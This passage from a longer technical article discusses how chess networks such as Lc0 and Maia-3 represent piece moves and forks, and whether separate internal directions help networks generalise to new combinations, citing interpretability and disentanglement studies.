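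This is the binding problem in an attention head. The head combines "a knight can reach this square" with "that square is a bishop's move away" whether or not the piece and the movement belong together. Separate knight, bishop and rook heads would avoid the error because each could match one type of movement to the pieces that move that way. The developers' explanation fits the example, but they offer it as a belief and report no experiment testing it.

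### Filters cut to the shape of a move

Designers can build piece movement into the filters of a convolutional network, which has no attention heads. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave, in *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, started with filters that cover 5 × 5 squares and fixed 16 of the 25 weights in each at zero. The knight filter keeps the centre and the eight knight jumps. The rook and bishop filters keep the centre and the squares up to two steps away along their lines. Each of the 24 squares around the centre belongs to exactly one of the three filters.

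Training still sets the nine remaining weights in each filter. A knight filter covers a complete knight's move in one layer, but a rook's move of seven squares takes at least four layers. In the version with all three shapes, each shape applies to a third of the channels.

Mathiot and colleagues trained networks on a million of Lc0's games and had them play each other at three speeds. As a control, they used random filters that also had nine weights. The table gives results for MobileNets, which filter each channel separately before mixing the channels. The networks in each column ran at nearly the same speed, and each played 3,000 games, so the maximum score was 3,000 points.

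| Filters | 6 blocks, 96 channels | 6 blocks, 192 channels | 18 blocks, 96 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, rook and bishop | 1,884.5 | 1,842 | 1,856.5 |
| Rook and bishop | 1,902.5 | 1,754.5 | 1,801 |
| Full 5 × 5 | 1,682.5 | 1,419 | 1,235 |
| Random | 1,599 | 1,057.5 | 1,544.5 |

Both chess designs beat the random filters and the full 5 × 5 filters at every size. Adding knight filters helped in the two larger networks but not in the smallest. Mathiot and colleagues suggest that a network with few channels gains more from rook and bishop shapes, because more pieces move along those lines. The chess filters may also have done better than the random ones because they cover more squares. If each layer used a single random pattern, as their description seems to say, it would reach only 8 of the 24 surrounding squares, while the three chess filters together reach all of them.

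The benefit did not carry over to the residual blocks that AlphaZero uses. There, the combination of knight, rook and bishop filters scored lower than random filters at two of the three sizes, and ordinary 3 × 3 filters beat it at all three. The ordinary filters also ran faster, so the search could examine more positions. The benefit of piece-shaped filters therefore seems to depend on the rest of the design, though these experiments do not show why.

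The three approaches differ in how much they leave to training. Mathiot and colleagues chose which channels follow knight moves, so finding such channels in their networks would not show which patterns training tends to produce. An attention bias makes a knight pattern easy to express but does not require one. The 22 knight heads in Lc0 are therefore a result of training, although Lc0's input and attention biases made them easier to learn.

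### Testing whether two threats add up

A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. If it attacks the king and queen, the opponent has to get out of check, and the knight can then capture the queen. A network might score the fork by adding one amount for the check and another for the attack on the queen, or it might also add an extra amount for the combination.

The test compares a move's logit $z$ in four versions of a position:

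$$I = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{check}} - z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{neither}}$$

As with the directions and distances of queen-style moves, the interaction $I$ is zero if the effects of the two parts add. It has to be calculated from logits, because the softmax can create an interaction between probabilities even when there is none between logits. In the following invented example, a check adds 2 to the logit and an attack on the queen adds 3.

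| Threats made by the move | Logit | Probability against strong alternatives | Probability against weak alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| Check | 2 | 27% | 88% |
| Attack on the queen | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Both | 5 | 88% | 99% |

The logits add exactly. If the probabilities did too, the fork would have a probability of 72 per cent against strong alternatives and 133 per cent against weak ones. Judged by its probabilities, the same additive network would therefore seem to overvalue forks against strong alternatives and undervalue them against weak ones.

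Adding the same number to every logit in a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training does not fix the logits' overall level. Removing a queen may change that level because it creates a different position. A safer test would subtract the logit of a reference move that is legal in all four versions and unrelated to the threats.

We also have good reason to expect an interaction between the two threats. The opponent can answer a harmless check by moving the king, or an attack on the queen alone by moving the queen, but only the fork wins the queen by force. A network that just added the two threats would tend to overrate the separate threats or underrate the fork.

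Maia-3's source–destination head allows either result. If both threats change only the destination's key $k$, by $a$ and $b$, their effects on its dot product with the origin's query $q$ add:

$$q \cdot (k + a + b) = q \cdot k + q \cdot a + q \cdot b$$

If one threat changes the query by $a$ and the other changes the key by $b$, the result includes an extra term:

$$(q + a) \cdot (k + b) = q \cdot k + a \cdot k + q \cdot b + a \cdot b$$

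The term $a \cdot b$ is the interaction, so two threats can have separate directions and still produce a score greater than the sum of their individual scores.

### Fork experiments on Maia-3

In 2026, an independent researcher tried this test on the smallest Maia-3 network, which has about five million parameters and eight layers, and described the results in a series of forum posts. The researcher set the network to imitate very strong players and collected 500 knight forks of a king and queen from online games, including only forks in which the knight's move was not a capture and the opponent could not immediately capture the knight.

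The researcher used a logit lens to track each fork's score through the network, recording where the move's logit first passed 2.5, a threshold the posts describe as somewhat arbitrary. For most forks, this happened just after the sixth attention layer. The table gives the share of moves that first passed 2.5 there.

| Move | Share first passing the threshold after the sixth attention layer |
|---|---|
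| Fork of king and queen | About 92% |
| Same move with the queen removed, leaving a check | About 70% |
| Same move with the king relocated, leaving an attack on the queen | 32% |
| Same move with neither threat | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | About 18% |

The first control, the second-best move, had a low figure, so the sixth attention layer is unlikely to be simply where good moves receive high scores. The check-only moves support the same conclusion, because only 172 of the 500 were still the network's first choice, yet about 70 per cent passed the threshold at that layer. The moves that attacked only the queen were less concentrated in one layer, and about 29 per cent passed the threshold at the seventh attention layer.

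These percentages count where logits cross a threshold and give little information about how large the logits are, although they happen to look additive (70 + 32 − 6 = 96, close to 92). The researcher also calculated $I$ from the logits themselves. It stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end.

The posts conclude that the network represents forks mainly as a sum of two threats. This describes the middle layers reasonably well, as far as the logit lens can measure them. But the lens misses any information that the policy head cannot yet read, so those layers could contain a separate fork feature in another form. At the output, an interaction of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the fork by about 4.5. If that figure is reliable, the network's final score includes a substantial bonus for combining the two threats, as good chess would require.

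Features found by other methods fit part of this account. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder, a form of dictionary learning that describes what a layer computes, on two layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. One feature in the fourth layer marked squares where a knight could move to give check. They labelled each feature of this kind from the positions that activated it most, so we can't tell from the label how the network uses the feature when scoring a fork.

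### From fork detector to knight-move head

To find what produced the jump in the sixth layer, the researcher removed the output of each attention head there in turn. Removing head 5 (counting from zero) lowered the fork's logit by an average of about 2.8 to 2.9 across 100 positions, while removing any other head changed it by at most 0.14. The fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions without head 5, compared with at most 11 without any other head.

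The head appeared to assemble forks from their two threats, but it could have been a head for knight moves in general, because every fork in the sample was a knight move and the head's attention bias had almost exactly the shape of a knight's jumps. Ablating the head did not establish that it adds the threats together either, because removing a head that carried only one of them could also lower the score.

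The last post tested the head on 250 positions where a pawn could fork a king and queen. Removing the head changed the pawn move's logit by only 0.10 on average, and in the opposite direction, so the head is not a general fork detector. Other tests examined different kinds of knight moves.

| Knight move | Average change in its logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Good move that makes a real threat | −0.67 |
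| Good quiet move | −0.30 |
| Bad move that makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet move | +0.78 |

A positive change means the head normally lowers the move's score. The post therefore calls the head a "knight move auditor" that supports useful knight moves and suppresses pointless ones.

The definitions of good and bad moves weaken this evidence. A good move was the network's own first choice, and a bad one ranked low in its policy. The head contributes to that ranking, so sorting moves this way tends to select good moves that the head supported and bad moves that it suppressed. An independent chess engine could provide labels without this problem.

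A separate test avoids most of this circularity by sorting moves by which piece the knight attacks. In positions where the attack posed no real danger, removing the head raised the move's logit by 0.56 when the target was a queen and by 0.13 when it was a rook. Removing the head made almost no difference for a bishop and lowered the logit by 0.11 for a pawn. The head therefore seems to distinguish real threats from empty ones, at least when the target is a queen or rook.

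Checkmate is another confounder. In the posts' main example of a fork, the knight's move gives checkmate whether or not the queen is on the board. The sample did not exclude such positions, so some of the check-only moves may have scored highly because they won the game. The positions also came from games in which a person had played the fork, so the sample may leave out forks that people find difficult.

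These are exploratory results by one author on one small network at high skill settings. The narrower interpretation of the head is more convincing than the original because it held up in the comparison with pawn forks. It also fits the usual idea of a module, since removing the head greatly affects one of the two kinds of move tested and barely changes the other. The additive account of forks needs a stricter test that excludes checkmates, measures each logit against a reference move, and includes the larger versions of Maia-3.

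## Whether separate directions help a network handle new combinations

Training data cannot include every combination of pieces, squares and threats. People often expect separate directions to help with the missing ones. If a network stores the parts of a combination separately, and its later layers treat each part the same way in every context, then what it learned about the parts should carry over to new combinations. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

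### Why both conditions are needed

Suppose a network stores each queen-style move as a direction plus a distance, and its later layers compute some quantity $F$ by adding a value for each part:

$$F(d, r) = f(d) + g(r)$$

Three moves then determine a fourth:

$$F(\text{east}, 3) = F(\text{east}, 1) + F(\text{north}, 3) - F(\text{north}, 1)$$

If training has taught the network the values 2, 4 and 1 for the three moves on the right, it gives "three east" the value 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 without training on that move. In the same way, the values of 14 of the 56 queen-style moves are enough to determine the other 42. One such set is "one north", the one-square moves in the other seven directions, and the six longer moves north.

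The first condition for handling new combinations is that the network stores distance and direction separately. A local code does not do this, so training on the three moves would teach the network nothing about "three east".

The second condition is that later layers treat all combinations of direction and distance the same way. A network can store direction and distance separately and still have a later unit that responds only to "three north". Training could then lead the network to produce the value 4 through this unit instead of through the values for "north" and "three". The network would get "three north" right without learning anything about "three east".

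Even if both conditions hold, the network's answer for a new combination is right only if the quantity is a sum. In the earlier position with a rook on d4, the quantity was not a sum, because the best distance depended on the direction.

### Networks that receive the parts separately

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether the first condition is enough. They trained variational autoencoders to reconstruct pictures of simple shapes that varied in size, rotation and position. A code for such pictures is disentangled if each number in it tracks just one of these properties.

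In the easiest test, Montero and colleagues divided the range of each property into three and left one of the resulting 243 groups of combinations out of training, a set of ellipses in the bottom right corner. All the models could draw the missing pictures, however disentangled their codes were. In a harder test, they left out every square on the right half of the picture but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. All the models failed. Those with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

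None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that took the true properties as input. It failed too, which means the problem lay in the layers after the code. They concluded that all the models relied on overall similarity to the training pictures.

*Lost in Latent Space* (2022) studied 17 learning methods and also contradicted the idea that disentangled codes bring this kind of generalisation. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested classifiers on new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes. Their accuracy was often no better than guessing, although the same models classified unseen pictures accurately when the test set was a random sample. The new combinations must therefore have caused the errors.

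In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) examined the later layers of a network that received a horizontal and a vertical coordinate through separate neurons and had to draw a blurred spot at that location. Training left out a block of locations in the middle of the picture but included every value of each coordinate. For a location in the missing block, the network drew several spots by overlaying memorised pictures that shared one of its coordinates. Measurements at each layer showed the two coordinates gradually mixing.

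Adding pictures of single stripes to the training data fixed this. Each stripe showed one coordinate alone, as a vertical or horizontal line, so pictures $N$ pixels wide required only $2N$ stripes. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes at new locations, and a few training pictures of spots were enough to turn the crossings into spots. The total data needed grew in proportion to $N$, compared with $N^3$ for training on spots alone. Liang and colleagues got a similar improvement by making the network turn each coordinate into its own picture-sized grid, with a penalty that kept the grids simple. Both methods made the network represent each part separately, in the same form as its output. The task is artificial, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that these methods will work everywhere.

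### The geometry that new combinations require

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, assumed that a network handles new combinations and asked what its activations must then look like. The network is fixed, and gradient descent trains a linear probe for each property on only some of the combinations. They require every probe to be right on all combinations and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from.

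For properties with two values each, they prove that the activation vector must be a sum with one vector per property. The difference between the vectors for a property's two values must also be at right angles to the corresponding difference for every other property. This geometry is also sufficient for linear probes trained in this way.

In an invented example of why the angle matters, a network stores four moves in two dimensions, and a probe learns to recognise "east" from the first three.

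| Move | Activations at right angles | Activations that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One north | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| One east | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Three north | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Three east (not in training) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In both columns, the fourth vector is the sum of the second and third, so both codes are additive. On data like these, gradient descent ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In both columns, this boundary classifies a move as "east" if its first number is above 0.5, which is correct for "three east" in the first column but wrong in the second. Training does not produce a probe that adds the two numbers, although such a probe would classify all four moves in the second column correctly.

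Uselis and colleagues examined image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of one vector per property explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Probes trained on only 10 per cent of all combinations did better on unseen combinations in models whose activations were closer to such sums. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a model with random weights.

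Stronger models might improve in both respects, so this correlation does not show that the geometry causes the better results. The probes are also tested only on naming the parts of a picture. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the decoders that failed had several non-linear layers after the separate code, while the theorem covers only a linear readout. A chess network with separate directions for "queen" and "d1" halfway through could likewise mix them again before its policy head.

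### When similarity to memorised cases is enough

Relying on similarity to training examples, which is Montero and colleagues' explanation, can give exactly the same answers as reusing parts, even though the two seem like opposites. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models, which approximate neural networks whose internal representations change little during training. A kernel model gives each training example a weight. To answer a new case, it multiplies each weight by the similarity between that example and the new case, then adds up the results.

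The three moves from the start of the section illustrate this, with similarity measured as the number of parts two moves share. The weights that reproduce the values 1, 2 and 4 are −2 for "one north", 2 for "one east" and 3 for "three north". For example, "one east" shares two parts with itself and one with "one north", so its value is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. The new move "three east" shares one part with "one east", one with "three north" and none with "one north". Its value is therefore 2 + 3 = 5, the same as when the network adds a value for each part.

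A network that answers correctly on a new combination may therefore still rely on similarity to memorised cases. The kind of similarity matters more. If the network counts shared parts, memorised examples lead to the same answer as separate rules for the parts, but if it compares overlapping pixels, as with the squares on the right, it draws the wrong shape.

Most networks also respond to whole combinations, which weakens the result. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one of their tasks, a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 but trains only on pairs that contain a zero. If each number accounts for 40 per cent of the representation and the pair for 20 per cent, the model gets all the training pairs right but gives only two thirds of the correct total for new pairs. For 3 + 2, it answers about 3.3. The total falls short because part of each training answer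 comes from the memorised pair, and that part is missing for a new pair. More training pairs reduce the error. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on images of the numbers or on other picture categories underestimated new totals in a similar way.

The theory also implies that when inputs have two parts, a kernel model's output for a new pair can only be the sum of one value for each part, even if the model can learn any set of training pairs. It therefore cannot learn from A = B and B = C that A = C, because whether two items match depends on both items together. Additive readout vectors have the same limit.

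The training data can mislead a network even when a sum would work. In another task, a context signal decided which of two features determined the answer. In the hardest version, context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the deep networks did worse than chance on the new combinations, as the theory predicted for models that use this shortcut. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), the relationship between separate codes and generalisation to new combinations is still unclear, and models with highly separate codes can fail when the properties interact.

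### The amazon

An amazon is a chess-variant piece that can move like a queen or a knight. Queen-style and knight-style moves never overlap, so the amazon's moves are exactly the sum of two familiar sets of moves. This is a thought experiment, since no published experiment appears to have trained a chess network without amazons and then tested it on one.

AlphaZero's input has no grid for amazons, which can move like a queen or a knight, but an experimenter could mark an amazon's square in both the queen grid and the knight grid. The policy head would need no changes, because it already has a plane for every move an amazon can make. The network could reuse the readout vectors for those moves, along with anything its earlier layers compute about how pieces move, such as that a piece in the way blocks a queen's line but not a knight's jump. In a transformer, the attention heads for knights,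 bishops and rooks could all respond to the amazon.

Whether separate directions help a network handle an amazon, a piece that can move like a queen or a knight, depends partly on how training treats illegal moves. In ordinary chess, a queen can't legally make knight-style moves. If training doesn't exclude illegal moves, the network may learn to lower the logits for knight-style moves from any square where it detects a queen. If the knight feature adds 3 to these logits and the queen feature subtracts 3, the effects cancel when both are present, and the network largely ignores the amazon's knight-style moves. If training excludes illegal moves, the network isn't trained to choose between queen-style and knight-style moves from the same square.

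Knowledge about when to move the piece would be harder to reuse, because an amazon, which combines the moves of a queen and a knight, can do things that neither can do alone. Suppose Black has only a king, on h8, and White puts an amazon on f6. The queen part gives check along the diagonal and covers g7, while the knight part covers g8 and h7, so the amazon gives checkmate without help. A queen on f6 would leave g8 and h7 free, and a knight there would not give check. A network that recognised checkmate from the squares under attack might still recognise this one, but a network that had learned that a queen needs help to give checkmate would miss it.

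Other judgements depend on the whole game, such as when to bring the amazon out and what to give up for it. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess with small rule changes and found that the pieces' values differed between variants (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). Adding a new piece would probably also change the value of the others, and a network could not learn this from the geometry of the new piece's moves.

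### Chess positions unlike those in training

The closest experiments use familiar pieces in unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move. They first removed roughly 2.5 million of about 528 million positions because these showed clear signs of a promotion, such as three queens of one colour or two bishops of one colour on squares of the same colour. They allowed the network to choose illegal moves.

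| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had never seen a player with more than two knights, but even on boards with up to 15 it chose a legal move 90.2 per cent of the time. Judged by agreement with Stockfish, its choice among the legal moves was hardly better than random. By a rough count, White typically has 60 to 70 legal moves on such a board, so a random one would match Stockfish's first choice 1 or 2 per cent of the time and be in its top ten about 15 per cent of the time. Matching Stockfish is a harsh test when many moves win, but the result fits what the amazon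 example suggests, which is that the network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over but its knowledge of which moves were good did not.

Much of the second kind also carried over in less extreme positions. On puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent on ordinary puzzles. It made only four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles, all with pinned pieces. These boards came from real games and otherwise resembled the training data. Performance declined gradually as positions became stranger, as expected if the network relied on similarity to its training positions, although a network that reused imperfect rules might decline in the same way.

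Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank but leaves the rules almost unchanged, so it tests a network's grasp of general principles separately from its memory of openings. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' network came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Against opponents on the website Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because human players also rely on memorised openings and so lose some strength in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way in both games.

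Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied concepts instead of moves. They probed an earlier transformer of the same size for six human concepts, including knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight. The standard chess positions came from an existing test suite, and experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best of their three types of probe, which looks for a direction that uses few neurons.

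| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
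| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

In the paper's detailed results, accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across all three types of probe when Chess960 removed opening theory, with an average of 7.6. This is 2 to 15 per cent of the original accuracy, a smaller drop than the 10 to 20 per cent fall in recognition given in the abstract.

The last column weakens Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. If the directions from standard chess had captured only memorised patterns, probes trained on Chess960 should have done much better on Chess960 positions. On average, they did slightly worse, at 72.0 per cent compared with 73.9. Chess960 positions may be harder to classify, as Lomasov and colleagues also suggest, though the probes trained on them may have done worse because they had so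 few examples. Either way, the directions from standard chess carried over fairly well, but the experiment does not test whether the network uses them to choose moves.

### Word arithmetic inside a language model

The rule that determined "three east" from three other moves is the same arithmetic as "king − man + woman = queen". In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested this arithmetic on the activations of the language model Llama-2-7b. For example, they subtracted the vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens", added the one for "China" and checked whether the nearest word was "Beijing".

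Accuracy on such tasks reached only 47 per cent with the raw activations. Feucht and colleagues suspected that unrelated information interfered, because a word's vector also encodes things like its spelling. They combined the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words, and used the resulting matrix to extract information about meaning from each activation vector. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent, and did not fall when they kept only 256 of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions. Heads that copy exact spellings worked better for changes in a word's form, such as "coding − code + dance = dancing".

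Adding a fixed vector cannot represent some relations, such as opposites. If one vector turned each word into its opposite, adding it to "possible" would give "impossible", and adding it again would have to give "possible". Only a vector of zeros does that, and it would leave "possible" unchanged the first time. In many of the errors on other tasks, the output was also one of the input words, as in the older tests of word vectors.

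Llama had seen all these words in training, so the experiment tests how the model stores the parts, not whether it can handle a new combination. Other work gives some evidence about how later layers use the parts. In a summary of their project, Feucht and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the language model GPT2-Medium, whose later layers produce a vector for "capital of". Adding this vector to the activations for "Poland" leads the model to output "Warsaw". *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes an idealised transformer in which one such vector works for every word in the task.

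In real models, the same change to the activations can work in one context and fail in another. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as "eighth" after "seventh". An item's position in its sequence had its own direction in the activations, and the paper used vector arithmetic to change the position along it. When the new position was later than the original, the change worked in 53 per cent of cases for months and 89 per cent for the numbers 20 to 29. It worked much less well for earlier positions, because the heads are biased towards later items whatever the input.

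### Changing one part of a trained model

Separate directions should also make a model easier to edit, because moving the activations along one direction does not affect a score whose readout vector is perpendicular to it. In the transformers that tracked five hidden machines in nearly orthogonal subspaces, an experimenter should be able to change the stored information about one machine while leaving the information about the other four almost unchanged.

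A translation experiment in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) comes close to changing one part alone. The experimenters replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from a different translation prompt. Replacing one group of heads changed the language of the model's answer for some language pairs. Replacing the heads that copy meanings changed the word's meaning instead. Removing either group reduced translation accuracy, because a correct translation needs both the right language and the right meaning. Removal alone would therefore not have shown that the groups do different jobs. The experiment shows that the two parts can change separately, but not that their directions are at right angles.

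If the directions overlap, an edit to one feature can leak into others, just as adding part of the knight-style readout vector also raised the queen-style score. Uselis and colleagues measured overlaps of about 0.1 in image models. With overlaps of that size, roughly a tenth of an edit would leak if the network read each feature along its own direction. This figure is calculated, because they did not edit the models.

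Experiments have measured side effects of editing but have not traced them to overlapping directions. For example, when Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed language models towards a probe's answer, they also made some previously right answers wrong. Overlapping directions could explain some of these errors, but the probe could also have been wrong, or the push too strong.

Later layers can compensate for overlap between features, so overlap does not always cause a leak. If one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.1, 0.995), a readout along (0, 1) detects the second and ignores the first. An edit can also have side effects when the features are at right angles. Suppose a move's compass direction and distance are separate where the experimenter makes the edit, but a later unit responds only to "three north". Changing north to east switches that unit off and changes any score that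 depends on it.
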